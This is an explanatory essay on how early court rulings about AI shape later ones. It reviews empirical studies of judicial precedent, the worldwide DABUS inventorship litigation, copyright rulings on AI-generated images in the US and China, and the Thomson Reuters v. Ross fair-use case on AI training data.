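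Legislatures are open to distortion too. Schauer cites Megan's Law, an American law on notifying communities about sex offenders, passed after the murder of a seven-year-old girl. Lobbyists also supply legislators with vivid examples. Schauer still suspects that a real case distorts more than an imagined one, because a judge has to resolve it, but he offers this as a hypothesis for others to test. In *Judges as Rulemakers*, Sherwin finds Schauer's account of the risks persuasive but thinks his overall verdict on the common law may be too harsh.

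The two positions are partly compatible. A lawsuit can reveal a lot about one AI system but little about how typical that system is. For example, excellent evidence about one chatbot's training may still be a poor basis for a rule that covers medical software. A court can reduce this problem by asking about other systems before it states a general rule.

### Narrow and broad first rulings

A court can also settle the dispute before it and leave many other questions open, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls judicial minimalism. He thinks this usually makes sense for highly complex constitutional questions that divide the public. Schauer suggests several ways for courts to delay making rules, such as giving narrower reasons or publishing no opinion. A court's adviser can be tentative too. In *Like Company*, a case about AI and copyright at the EU's highest court, the Advocate General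 gave provisional views.

Narrow rulings leave later courts less to undo and give them time to see which disputes are typical. But people have less guidance, and somebody has to pay for another lawsuit before the law becomes clearer. If the parties to that lawsuit settle, the question stays open. A narrow ruling can also influence more cases than the court intended. Lower courts will still reason from it by analogy, and Schauer warns that judges may interpret later disputes in terms of the first one.

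In Chen and Eraslan's model, a judge who could choose in each case whether her ruling would bind would never make an uninvestigated ruling binding. She would then investigate exactly as she does when precedent does not bind at all, so she would study the first case less carefully than she would under binding precedent. The same logic suggests that a court has less reason to study a question thoroughly when it can label its ruling narrow.

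A narrow ruling is therefore better when the record is thin and the court has no practical way to improve it. If the parties can supply good evidence about a range of AI systems, the court does more good by examining that evidence and stating a broader rule, which saves later courts from repeating the work.

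## Measured effects of precedent on judges

A later court that agrees with an earlier one might have decided the same way without the earlier ruling. To measure a precedent's effect, researchers have to compare judges who had it with similar judges who had a different precedent or could not find it as easily. Few studies manage this, and the results of two of the most ambitious seem to conflict. In one, Wikipedia articles changed which cases Irish judges cited. In the other, judges from seven countries decided much the same way whichever precedent they received.

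### Wikipedia articles about Irish cases

Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues (2022), in *Trial by Internet*, ran an experiment on working judges without their knowledge. They chose Ireland because only nine of its Supreme Court decisions had Wikipedia articles in early 2019. The team picked 154 other decisions, all cited fairly often, and matched them in pairs by year, area of law and citation record. They then had a Wikipedia article written on each decision, mostly by law students, with the same person writing both articles in a pair. The team published a random half and held back the rest.

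Publication raised a case's citations by 0.064 a month, or 39% of the earlier average, taking a typical case from about two citations a year to almost three. Nearly all of the increase came from the High Court, which hears cases at first instance. *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning* (Thompson, Luo and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the court's heavier caseload may explain this.

The wording of judgments also became more similar to that of the articles, even when the researchers excluded passages that the articles quoted from the cases. Some judges or their assistants had apparently borrowed a student's account of a precedent. Shared wording can therefore show that a ruling has spread, but it doesn't show that the later judge studied it.

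Thompson and colleagues believe that judges or their assistants consulted Wikipedia themselves. If only the parties' lawyers had used it, they argue, each side would have found cases to support it, and judges would have had to reject some of those cases, so negative citations should have risen along with positive ones.

| How the later judgment treated the case | Share of all citations | Change per case per month |
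|---|---|---|
| Positively, for example by following it | 12% | +0.023 |
| Neutrally, for example by discussing it | 86% | +0.036, but possibly zero |
| Negatively, for example by distinguishing it | 2% | Much smaller, and possibly zero |

These figures support the argument only weakly. Negative citations were so rare that doubling them would have added about 0.003 a month, an effect that an experiment of this size would probably not detect. The difference between positive and negative citations was also not statistically significant by the usual standard, since a gap that large would arise by chance 7% of the time.

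A more important limitation is that the researchers measured citations and wording but not which side won. The 154 decisions bound the High Court whether or not they had a Wikipedia article. A judge who found one there may simply have cited it in place of another case that stood for the same rule.

### Judges who received different precedents

In *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020) varied the content of the precedent instead. They recruited 299 judges at professional seminars in Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. Each judge had up to 55 minutes to decide an appeal against a war crimes conviction and give written reasons. The case depended on what counts as aiding and abetting, which the international tribunal's statute did not define.

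A computer randomly gave each judge one of three earlier decisions. One strongly supported upholding the conviction, and the other two supported overturning it, one weakly and one strongly. The one that strongly supported overturning it was a disguised version of the tribunal's real decision on the same facts, so it was about as close a precedent as possible. The computer also varied whether the defendant was remorseful or hateful, which had no legal bearing on his guilt.

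Judges who saw the strong precedent for overturning the conviction upheld it only 6 percentage points less often than judges who saw the precedent for upholding it. For the weak precedent, the gap was 5 points. The defendant's character made a difference of 9 points. Chance could plausibly explain all three gaps. American and Indian judges, who work in common law systems, did not respond more strongly to precedent than the other judges.

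Spamann and colleagues conclude that precedent has little effect on decisions, or at least not much more than such biases do. But their data are also compatible with a substantial effect. They estimate that the odds of upholding the conviction were between 0.7 and 4 times as high with the most favourable precedent as with the least favourable one. At the upper end, this could mean that 80% of judges upheld the conviction with the most favourable precedent and 50% with the least favourable.

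Some of the judges may have responded weakly because the case was so foreign to them. Therefore, in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 American federal judges an ordinary car accident case and varied the law that applied. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the result, and no evidence that sympathy for a party did. But with about 30 judges on each side of a comparison, the study could have detected only a large effect.

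### How both results can be true

The two experiments measured different things. A judge may decide a case on its facts and then look for authority to support the result. If so, a Wikipedia article that makes a supporting authority easier to find would lead her to cite that authority more often without changing who wins. The rise in positive citations in Ireland fits this explanation.

The Irish experiment made some precedents easier to find without changing their content, while in the laboratory every judge had the precedent on her screen and only its content varied. A busy High Court judge might overlook a useful case, but a judge with one short file and one precedent is unlikely to. Easy access could therefore matter a great deal in practice, even if judges who have read a precedent often feel free to depart from it.

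A third difference is the precedent's authority. The Irish Supreme Court's decisions bind the High Court. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann 2021), the published version of the seven-country experiment, describes the experiment's precedents as horizontal, meaning that they came from a court at the same level. No higher court could reverse the participants' decisions. The participants were closer than High Court judges to the position of a judge reading a foreign ruling on AI, although a foreign ruling has even less formal authority.

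Neither experiment tested whether easier access to a precedent changes who wins. If it does not, later courts could cite a well-publicised first ruling on AI many times and still decide cases as they would have without it.

### Precedents that bind

Studies of real cases find larger effects when the precedent comes from a higher court. Daniel Chen's *Judicial compliance in district courts* examines American lawsuits in which a creditor asked the court to make a company's owners pay its debts. Lawyers call this piercing the corporate veil. The legal test is a loose list of factors, so judges have a lot of discretion.

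A new precedent also changes which disputes people bring to court, so a simple comparison of cases before and after it is misleading. Chen avoided this problem by counting, for each of 425 cases, only the relevant appeals rulings issued while that case was pending. He also used the random assignment of appeals judges. Their backgrounds partly predict their votes, so the precedent that reached each trial court depended partly on chance.

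Trial courts were 29 to 37 percentage points more likely to make the owners pay after an appeals court in their region had done so. In the raw figures, plaintiffs won at least partly in 17 of the 20 judgments that followed such a ruling, compared with about 36 of the other 58.

The study's main weakness is that 347 cases ended without a judgment, leaving only those 78. Chen also used a statistical procedure to choose from many combinations of the appeals judges' characteristics, which can pick up chance patterns in a small sample. Still, an effect of about 30 points is near the upper end of the range consistent with the seven-country experiment, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

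Judges may follow higher courts because they fear reversal, as in Levy's model of ambitious judges. Chen found that appeals rulings reversing a trial judge had no significant extra effect on other trial judges. He takes this as a sign that fear of reversal is not the main motive. But the sample is too small to settle the question, and a judge might fear reversal just as much after reading a ruling that upheld a colleague.

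Franke, Huang and Li, in *Securities Law Precedents, Litigation Risk, and Misreporting*, studied 438 appeals court precedents on investors' lawsuits against companies. When an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit about false accounts, trial courts in its region became about 7% more likely to dismiss similar suits already pending. Precedents issued after the trial court had ruled showed no such effect, which suggests the result does not simply reflect lasting differences between regions.

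In the same study, three more lenient precedents were associated with a fall of about 10% in the odds that investors would sue a company that had misreported its accounts, and a rise of about 23% in the odds that a company in the region would misreport. These are correlations, and something else about a region could affect both its courts and its companies. But if the precedents caused these changes, counting later court decisions would miss much of a ruling's influence, because rulings would also affect whether companies misreport and whether investors sue.

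How much of a ruling binds later judges also depends on the rules for reading it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, has broadened its definition of a holding to include points that a panel deliberately decided even if the result did not require them. *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent* (2023) finds that after this change, the court followed its own precedent more often in cases where the parties disputed whether a passage was holding or dicta. This is a before-and-after comparison in a single court, so other changes may have contributed. According to the article, such a definition also tempts judges to decide more than they need to and gives outlying opinions more influence. If the first court to rule on an AI question speculated about systems not before it, those statements could then bind later panels.

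### Precedents that only persuade

Much of a first ruling's potential influence lies outside its own court system, where nobody has to follow it and the measured effects are smaller and less consistent. Franke and colleagues found that American trial courts were 26 times more likely to cite a precedent from their own circuit than one from another circuit. Some of this gap exists because trial courts must follow their circuit's appeals court. Lawyers may also know local cases best.

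Precedents from other circuits did not explain how trial courts ruled, either. Such precedents are the closest domestic parallel to a foreign ruling, so the result suggests that persuasive precedent usually changes little. However, the comparison covers many ordinary rulings on questions the local circuit may already have answered. A first ruling on a question that is new everywhere could carry more weight.

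In *Making Law in the United States Courts of Appeals* (2002), the political scientist David Klein traced how appeals courts treated new legal rules that another circuit had announced on questions the Supreme Court had not settled. Judges' political leanings affected whether they adopted a rule, but so did the reputation of the judge who wrote it and the rule's reception in other circuits. Cascade models predict roughly this pattern, but we would also expect it if respected judges write better rules and several courts independently recognise a good rule. Observational data cannot easily separate the two explanations.

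Courts may still disagree on a question after decades of decisions. *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, 2010) traces the economic loss rule through 461 American state appeals decisions on construction disputes from 1970 to 2005. The rule generally stops people from suing for negligence when they have lost only money. For example, a homeowner whose new roof leaks but has hurt nobody would have to rely on her contract with the builder.

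The rule developed differently from state to state, and the states did not settle on a common version. Federal decisions had some influence on state courts, even though they were not binding. The study covers one rule in one industry, chosen partly because courts disputed it, so it cannot be used to estimate how often law converges. It shows that a run of early rulings can fail to lock in a rule even among courts that share a language and a legal tradition. That is evidence against a strong cascade, although each state may have locked in its own version.

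### Why citations are weak evidence of influence

A court may cite an earlier ruling to reject it, or without taking a clear position on it. In the Irish data, 86% of citations were neutral in this second sense, so a study that counts every citation as a sign of influence would mostly be counting neutral ones.

Even a case cited with approval may not have affected the result. Chang and Miller acknowledge in *Decay of Precedents in State Supreme Courts* that judges may add citations to look authoritative or to disguise their own policy preferences, and that law clerks draft many opinions. They still consider citations a reasonably reliable measure of a case's impact, mainly because anyone can observe and count them. This is a fair defence for studies that compare thousands of cases, but it helps much less in deciding whether one particular ruling changed another.

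*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports on the American judges in the seven-country experiment. Their written reasons discussed the precedent but not the defendant's character. The precedent had no detectable effect on their decisions, but the rate at which they upheld the conviction differed by 45% between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more.

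*Precedents and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2021) found that precedent seemed to have a significant influence on Chinese judges' decisions, although China prohibits judges from citing earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment. In past surveys, most Chinese judges had said that precedent played at most a marginal role. The judges in the study spent more time reading earlier cases than statutes but rarely mentioned the precedent in their reasons.

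Chance may explain some of this contrast, because the experiment included only 29 American and 47 Chinese judges. Studying seven countries also made it more likely that at least one would show an effect by chance. But the researchers could detect both patterns only because they assigned the precedents at random. Someone who read only the judges' written reasons would have concluded that precedent influenced the Americans and not the Chinese.

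National differences in how courts write opinions make comparisons between countries harder still. *New Empirical Study in Comparative Law* describes research on 240 opinions by the highest courts of England, France and Germany, half from the 1880s and half from 2007 to 2016. English courts engaged more with earlier cases than German courts did, but the difference was one of degree, and most German opinions already cited and distinguished precedents in the 1880s. French supreme court opinions are traditionally terse, so if one doesn't mention a foreign ruling on AI, the court may have ignored the ruling or may have considered it without saying so.

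Copied mistakes and borrowed language are better evidence than citations that judges drew on an earlier ruling. Drafts, lawyers' briefs and hearing transcripts can also show whether the judges had access to it. None of this proves that they would otherwise have decided differently, but it can sometimes rule out that they reached the same answer independently.

### How quickly citations fade

Most precedents lose citations steadily as they age. Chang and Miller analysed almost half a million citations involving the supreme courts of all fifty American states. The number of citations fell by a roughly constant proportion each year, which is exponential decay. If a case starts with *C* citations a year and the number halves every *h* years, then after *t* years it receives:

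*C* × (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

Opinions from different courts lose citations at different speeds. Chang and Miller cite a 1976 study by William Landes and Richard Posner of federal appeals court decisions from 1974 and 1975. Citations of Supreme Court opinions halved after 18.5 years, and citations of other courts' opinions halved after 8.8 years. At the 8.8-year rate, a case would receive about 21% of its original yearly citations after 20 years. About 10% of the published opinions in Chang and Miller's own sample were never cited.

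Chang and Miller interpret the decline as a loss of precedential force, which is probably right for many cases. But a successful first ruling can also lose citations while its rule still governs. Once later courts in the same system have adopted the rule, lawyers can cite the most recent of those decisions instead. People may also stop litigating a question that everyone regards as settled, as Schauer's argument about clear rules suggests.

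It is hard to compare a forgotten ruling with a fully accepted one by counting citations, because courts can stop citing a ruling while still applying its rule. Researchers can do better by tracing the rule through later cases, including those that cite only the ruling's successors. Such a study of an AI ruling might find that it had the most influence after courts stopped citing it.

Citation counts for recent AI rulings are also incomplete. If a case's yearly citations halve every 8.8 years, it receives only about a third of its lifetime total in its first five years. The share could be smaller for AI rulings, because the number of lawsuits is growing and many of the courts that might cite an early ruling have not yet faced the question.

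## The same AI inventor and author claims in many countries

The best way to compare courts would be to give them all the same case, and Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, has come close to doing that. In late 2018 he filed two British patent applications, for a food container and a flashing emergency light, and later filed for the same inventions in many other countries. Each time, he named DABUS, an AI system he had built, as the inventor. He told New Zealand's patent office that he had no expertise in designing containers or lights.

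Thaler and his collaborators, among them the law professor Ryan Abbott, wanted to establish that an AI system can invent and that its owner can hold the patent. In *Thaler v Comptroller* (Court of Appeal, 2021), Lord Justice Arnold called the British applications a test case. The British and Australian courts took Thaler's word that DABUS had worked alone, because the patent offices did not dispute it.

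| Date | Body | Decision on DABUS |
|---|---|---|
| 4 December 2019 | UK patent office | Refused |
| 27 January 2020 | European Patent Office | Refused |
| 22 April 2020 | US patent office | Refused |
| 21 September 2020 | High Court, London | Upheld the refusal |
| 28 July 2021 | South African patent office | Granted a patent naming DABUS |
| 30 July 2021 | Federal Court of Australia, one judge | Ruled that an AI system can be an inventor |
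| 2 September 2021 | US district court, Virginia | Upheld the refusal |
| 21 September 2021 | Court of Appeal, London | Upheld the refusal by two votes to one |
| 11 November 2021 | German Federal Patent Court | Rejected DABUS but let Thaler name himself and mention it |
| 21 December 2021 | European Patent Office, board of appeal | Upheld the refusal |
| 13 April 2022 | Federal Court of Australia, five judges | Reversed the ruling of July 2021 |
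| 5 August 2022 | US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit | Upheld the refusal |
| 17 March 2023 | High Court of New Zealand | Upheld the refusal |
| 20 December 2023 | UK Supreme Court | Upheld the refusal |
| 16 May 2024 | Tokyo District Court | Upheld the refusal |
| 11 June 2024 | German Federal Court of Justice | Confirmed the German ruling of 2021 |
| 30 January 2025 | Japan's Intellectual Property High Court | Upheld the refusal |

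### South Africa and Australia accept the claim

South Africa's patent office did not examine whether an invention was new or inventive. It checked that the paperwork was in order and left disputes about validity to the courts. Thaler's application named DABUS as the inventor and arrived under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which lets an applicant begin in many countries with one filing. The office accepted it. The resulting patent was the world's first with an AI inventor, according to Jones Day's *Federal Circuit Affirms Patent Inventors Must Be Human, Not AI* (2022). However, the office gave no legal reasoning that a foreign judge could adopt, and a rival could still ask a South African court to revoke the patent.

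Two days later Thaler won a decision with full reasons in Australia. In *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents* (Federal Court of Australia, 2021), Justice Beach set aside the patent office's refusal of Thaler's application. It was the first court ruling anywhere in favour of an AI inventor (Allens, *World first*, 2021).

Beach relied on the fact that the Australian Patents Act neither defined "inventor" nor expressly excluded machines. He treated the word as an agent noun, like "computer" or "dishwasher", which can mean a person or a thing. A new clause in the Act also stated that its object was to promote economic wellbeing through innovation, and he thought patents for AI inventions would serve that object.

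Beach still had to explain who could own the patent, since a machine cannot. The Act allowed a grant to anyone who "derives title to the invention from the inventor", and he read "derives" broadly. Thaler owned the computer and the source code, and he possessed the output as soon as DABUS produced it. On this view, Thaler could derive title from DABUS even though DABUS never held title itself.

Beach took his description of DABUS largely from Thaler. He accepted it as AI "if it operates in the fashion that Dr Thaler has represented", and considered it only semi-autonomous. The patent commissioner complained on appeal that some of Beach's factual findings went beyond the evidence, but the appeal judges did not need to decide this.

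Five judges of the same court, sitting as the Full Court, reversed him in *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (Federal Court of Australia, 2022). The Act lists the people who may receive a patent, beginning with the inventor. The Full Court held that everyone else on the list must get their right from the inventor, directly or through others, and that something without a legal identity cannot assign anything. It also found that patent law since the English Statute of Monopolies of 1624 had been based on the assumption that inventors are human. The Full Court warned that judges should not decide what policy would be desirable and then call it the purpose of the statute, and said Beach appeared to have done this.

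Beach had also worried that nobody could patent an AI system's inventions if the system was not the inventor. The Full Court rejected that premise. The parties had agreed that Thaler was not the inventor, but who counts as an inventor is a question of law, and nobody had explored whether a human might qualify. The High Court of Australia refused to hear a further appeal, and Mallesons' *AI cannot be an inventor in Australia* called this "the end of the road" for the case there.

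### Why the favourable ruling did not spread

Beach's ruling stood for less than nine months, but other judges had a chance to follow it in that time. Tribunals in Virginia, London and Munich and at the European Patent Office all rejected DABUS as an inventor.

Thaler's side sent the London judges a copy of the Australian judgment after the hearing, but only Lord Justice Birss discussed it. He set it aside in one paragraph because the Australian legislation was "quite distinct" and included a local rule on naming the inventor. Birss, the judge most sympathetic to Thaler, dissented. He would have let the applications proceed because he thought British officials had to accept an applicant's honest belief that no human inventor existed. Even so, he agreed with his colleagues that an inventor must be a person. Arnold noted that similar test cases were pending abroad but said that the court had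 to apply the law of the United Kingdom.

Beach had treated foreign rulings in the same way. The High Court in London had rejected DABUS ten months before he ruled, but he wrote that what foreign decisions held "cannot assist me", because those decisions depended on the wording and context of foreign laws.

After April 2022 the ruling was no longer good law even in Australia. In *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents* (High Court of New Zealand, 2023), Justice Palmer reviewed the overseas cases and counted Australia among the countries that had decided against Thaler. South Africa's patent had no more influence than the Australian ruling. Morrison Foerster reported that the Federal Circuit, which hears American patent appeals, observed that the South African office "was not interpreting our Patent Act".

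By July 2021, three foreign patent offices and the London court had refused DABUS. With the South African grant and Beach's ruling on the other side, refusals led four to two. In the worked example of an information cascade, a lead of two is enough for a court to follow the majority whatever its own reading. We would therefore expect Beach's ruling to fail whether later courts copied the refusals or decided independently, so its failure does not show that they ignored one another. The reasons those courts gave are better evidence of whether they copied or decided independently.

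### Shared statutes and different reasons

The courts reached the same answer for different reasons. According to Fed Circuit Blog (2022), the Federal Circuit wrote that its task "begins – and ends" with the definition in the American statute. That statute defines an inventor as an "individual", which the Supreme Court had already held generally means a human being. The British statute defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention. IPwars' *UKSC rejects Thaler and DABUS* (2023) notes that the Australian Act has no such definition. At the European Patent Office, the board of appeal held that an inventor must have legal capacity. The Tokyo District Court relied partly on a Japanese law that describes inventions as products of human creative activity, and left any change to the legislature.

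New Zealand provides the best evidence that at least one judge reasoned independently, because Palmer disagreed with the English judges about what the same phrase meant. Both countries' statutes use the phrase "actual deviser", which the English judges had thought could mean only a person. Palmer found the text wide enough to include an AI system. He ruled against Thaler because Parliament had adopted the definition to stop importers from claiming to be inventors, and he thought Parliament should decide whether to extend it to machines.

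Legislators did most of the copying, decades earlier. Britain's Patents Act of 1949 and New Zealand's of 1953 each contain a sentence of nearly 80 words about the actual deviser of an invention, and the two sentences are almost identical except for the name of the country. Henry Hughes' *NZ High Court kicks Thaler AI inventor bid for touch* reported that Palmer described his decision as consistent with those in Australia and Britain, whose patent laws share a "common heritage" with New Zealand's.

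Judges also borrowed some reasoning from each other. Australia's Full Court agreed with "important aspects" of the London judges' reasoning, although it stressed that the wording of the two statutes differed. Lawyers on both sides of the Australian appeal had cited the London judgment. Judges also exchanged rulings directly. WIPO's *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (2022), a summary of the Full Court's decision, was written for a judges' forum at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. Seeing each other's rulings may have made judges more confident, but they agreed mostly because each was applying an older law written for human inventors.

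The agreement is also narrow. The courts were interpreting old statutes and did not decide whether patents for machine-made inventions would be good policy. The UK Supreme Court said explicitly that this was not the question before it. And because Thaler insisted that no human had invented anything, most of the rulings give little guidance on whether a scientist who uses AI can name herself as the inventor.

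German courts went further on that point. The Federal Patent Court let Thaler name himself as the inventor and add that he had prompted DABUS to create the invention. The Federal Court of Justice agreed, holding that a person can be the inventor if his contribution substantially influenced the result, even if an AI system did much of the work. Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court reached a similar result in June 2025. These rulings will probably matter to more applicants than the rejection of DABUS, because few applicants have a reason to leave their own names off a patent.

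### *Thaler v. Perlmutter*

Thaler also tested American copyright law. In 2018 he applied to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture generated by another of his AI systems, the Creativity Machine. He listed the machine as the author and himself as the owner. The US Copyright Office refused in 2019 and confirmed its refusal twice, the second time in February 2022. A federal judge in Washington upheld the decision in August 2023, and the appeals court there, the D.C. Circuit, did the same in March 2025.

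Like the Australian Full Court, the D.C. Circuit reasoned from the statute as a whole. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. An author's spouse and children can inherit certain rights, and an owner must sign a document to transfer the copyright. These rules make little sense for a machine. Thaler replied that the law treats an employer as the author of an employee's work, even when the employer is a company. The court held that a human must still have created the work.

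Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine. The court refused to consider this argument because he had told the Copyright Office that no human had contributed to the work. The holding therefore covers only works with no human author and leaves open how much a user must contribute to a work to count as its author.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 without comment (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The federal government had advised the Court to refuse, while people on both sides of the debate wanted it to clarify the law, according to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler's Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026). The refusal sets no precedent. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026) notes that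 it leaves the D.C. Circuit's opinion in place but "unaddressed by the Supreme Court". Other federal appeals courts remain free to disagree.

The Copyright Office's guidance affects more people than the court ruling, because most users of image generators claim some credit for the result. In February 2023 the office protected the text and layout of a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, but not the individual pictures its author had made with the image generator Midjourney. In a January 2025 report, the office concluded that prompts alone do not give a user enough control over the result to count as its author, at least with the tools then available. The artist Jason Allen has challenged this approach in a Colorado court. He says he used at least 624 prompts to make the image that the office refused to register.

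### *Li v. Liu* and its successors

The Beijing Internet Court took a more generous view of prompts in November 2023. Li had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman and posted it online. Liu used the picture to illustrate a poem, without permission and without Li's watermark. The court ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan, about $70.

Chinese copyright law protects original "intellectual achievements", and the court found such an achievement in Li's choices. Li had selected the model, written and arranged the prompts (including a list of things to avoid), and adjusted the settings after seeing early results. The court considered the software a tool and Li the author.

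The Beijing court's decision is compatible with *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, since both courts held that an AI system cannot be an author. Thaler denied making any creative contribution, whereas Li claimed one. The Beijing court disagrees instead with the US Copyright Office, which tends to regard prompts as instructions to the system. The same prompt can produce many different pictures, which supports the office's view that the user does not control the details. But a user who rejects dozens of results and revises the prompt each time exercises some judgment over the final picture.

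Chinese courts had ruled on machine-made works before *Li v. Liu*. In 2019 the Beijing court that later decided that case refused to treat a report generated by legal software as a protected work, because a human had not written it. Later that year a court in Shenzhen protected a financial article produced by Dreamwriter, a program belonging to the technology company Tencent, citing the choices that Tencent's staff had made about data and templates. The Beijing court's earlier refusal did not prevent it from protecting Li's picture four years later.

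Chinese courts have since asked the same question about the user's choices, with mixed results:

- A court in Changshu protected a picture of a heart-shaped balloon installation on a river. The user had revised the prompts repeatedly and edited the image in Photoshop.
- A court in nearby Zhangjiagang refused to protect pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs. The designer had used simple prompts and could not show how original choices had shaped the result.
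- In 2025 the Beijing Internet Court rejected a claim from a user who had kept no record of making the picture and could only offer a later reconstruction.

Under these rulings, users who want protection need to save their prompts and drafts. The later courts may have taken their approach from *Li v. Liu* or reached it from the same statutory definition of a work. Because Chinese judges cannot cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, the published reasons may not show which happened.

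A month before *Li v. Liu*, a court in Prague also looked for evidence of authorship. It refused to protect an image made with the generator DALL-E because the claimant offered no proof beyond personal testimony. Courts could easily come to require such proof without copying one another, since anyone who sues over a copyright may have to prove who made the work.

### An early American answer that did not last

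The rulings against DABUS did not settle how much a human must contribute to an invention made with AI. In February 2024 the US patent office tried to answer that question. It borrowed a test from *Pannu v. Iolab*, a 1998 case about joint inventors, and asked whether a human had contributed significantly to each claimed invention. Merely giving an AI system a problem was not enough, but designing a prompt to draw out a particular solution might be.

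The office withdrew this guidance in November 2025, after 21 months. It now argues that a test for joint inventors makes no sense when only one person is involved, because the test compares people's contributions and an AI system is not a person. Examiners instead apply the traditional test of conception, under which a human must have formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. The office now compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and research databases.

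The new test in the guidance may not help applicants. Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for a drug that blocks a certain protein, and it returns a finished molecule that she had never imagined. Under the old test she could point to a carefully designed prompt, but now she has to show that she formed the idea of that molecule in her own mind. A court may doubt that recognising a good answer is enough. The guidance does not bind courts, so the question may stay open until somebody challenges such a patent.

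Both versions state that an AI system cannot be an inventor. The office had to keep that position because the Federal Circuit had ruled on it, but the office could replace its own test by publishing a new notice.

### Whether any of these answers has locked in

No court abroad adopted Beach's ruling, so it fails the first part of the test for lock-in. The 2020 London ruling does better on that part because many later bodies gave the same answer, though only some used the same reasoning.

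A different order of rulings probably would not have changed the result in most countries. If Beach had ruled before anyone else, the American statute would still have used the word "individual", and the Full Court would still have had the same grounds for reversing him. The result in New Zealand is less certain. Palmer thought the text could include AI and noted that his decision was consistent with Australia's. If Beach's ruling had stood, Palmer might have been more willing to extend the law. New Zealand's Court of Appeal was due to hear Thaler's challenge on 24 February 2026, according to RNZ.

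A country that decided to recognize AI inventors would have to revise much of its patent law, but it would have faced nearly the same work in 2019, before any of these rulings. Other countries' rules do create one disadvantage for a country that changes its law alone. An applicant who files abroad can normally keep the date of the first application, but the US patent office refuses this if that application names AI as the sole inventor. Applicants who named only an AI at home would therefore find it harder to get a matching US patent. Most applicants can avoid the problem by naming a human, so they have little reason to press for a change.

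The American copyright rule could become harder to change as people rely on it. It lets anyone copy a picture that has no human author, so businesses can build products on such pictures. If Congress later granted copyright in existing ones, those businesses would have to pay or stop using them. That change would have caused almost no disruption when Thaler applied in 2018, but the disruption grows as people reuse more of these pictures. Congress could avoid most of it by protecting only new works.

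## Training on copyrighted works in United States courts

Most of the courts that rejected DABUS could point to a definition or a list in a patent statute. American judges have less to go on when they decide whether a company may train an AI system on copyrighted works without permission. The answer usually depends on fair use, a defence that excuses some copying that would otherwise infringe copyright. Reed Smith's *When Standards Become Law, Fair Use Kicks In* compares it to a safety valve. The Copyright Act tells courts to weigh four factors:

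1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. A use with a new purpose, which courts call transformative, is more likely to be fair.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work. Novels get more protection than factual writing.
3. How much of the work the defendant copied.
4. The effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

The Act gives no formula for combining the factors, so two judges can agree on the facts and still decide a case differently. An early ruling therefore has more room to influence later ones than it did in the inventor cases.

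### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* in the trial court

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database that American lawyers use to look up court decisions. Its editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in each decision. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a rival search engine that answered plain-language questions with passages from court opinions. The system was not generative, so it wrote no text of its own.

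To train its AI legal search engine, Ross hired a contractor that produced about 25,000 memos. Each memo posed a legal question and gave four to six passages from court opinions, labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". The memo writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020. It argued that the questions were essentially headnotes with question marks at the end, according to *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (District of Delaware, 2023). Ross replied that lawyers had drafted the questions.

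Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting temporarily as a trial judge in Delaware, decided in September 2023 that a jury should resolve most of the case, including fair use. He thought the copying might be transformative if the system had analyzed the headnotes only to find patterns in language. As the trial approached in August 2024, he studied the material again, postponed the trial and invited new arguments. In February 2025 he acknowledged that he had been wrong and ruled for Thomson Reuters on fair use without a jury (Bibas, 2025).

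He had changed his mind on several points. In 2023 he had relied on cases that let programmers copy software to reach the unprotected functions inside it. He now reasoned that those programmers had needed to copy, while Ross had not. He also concluded that Ross had harmed the market for Westlaw and a potential market for training data. He considered it irrelevant whether Thomson Reuters had ever used the headnotes for training, writing in a passage quoted by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough."

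Bibas had also compared individual headnotes with the memo questions and the original opinions. Ross's own expert had identified 2,830 headnotes that the questions closely resembled. Bibas decided that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying of 2,243 of them.

Levi, Feirman and colleagues (2025) called Bibas's change unexpected in *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case*. He could change his answer because an interim ruling does not bind the judge who issued it. If other courts had adopted his first answer in the meantime, his reversal would not have changed their rulings.

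### The first appellate ruling

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, agreed to hear Ross's appeal before any trial. The two sides disagreed about how much was at stake. Ross's lawyer told the judges in June 2026 that the fair use ruling "brings into question the core technology of the AI revolution" (Third Circuit, 2026, transcript). Thomson Reuters had argued in its brief that the dispute differed from other cases about AI training (Hughes, 2025, *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*).

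On 29 September 2026 the court ruled for Thomson Reuters. This was the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves wrote for the three-judge panel that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case" (Montgomery-Reeves, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, 2026).

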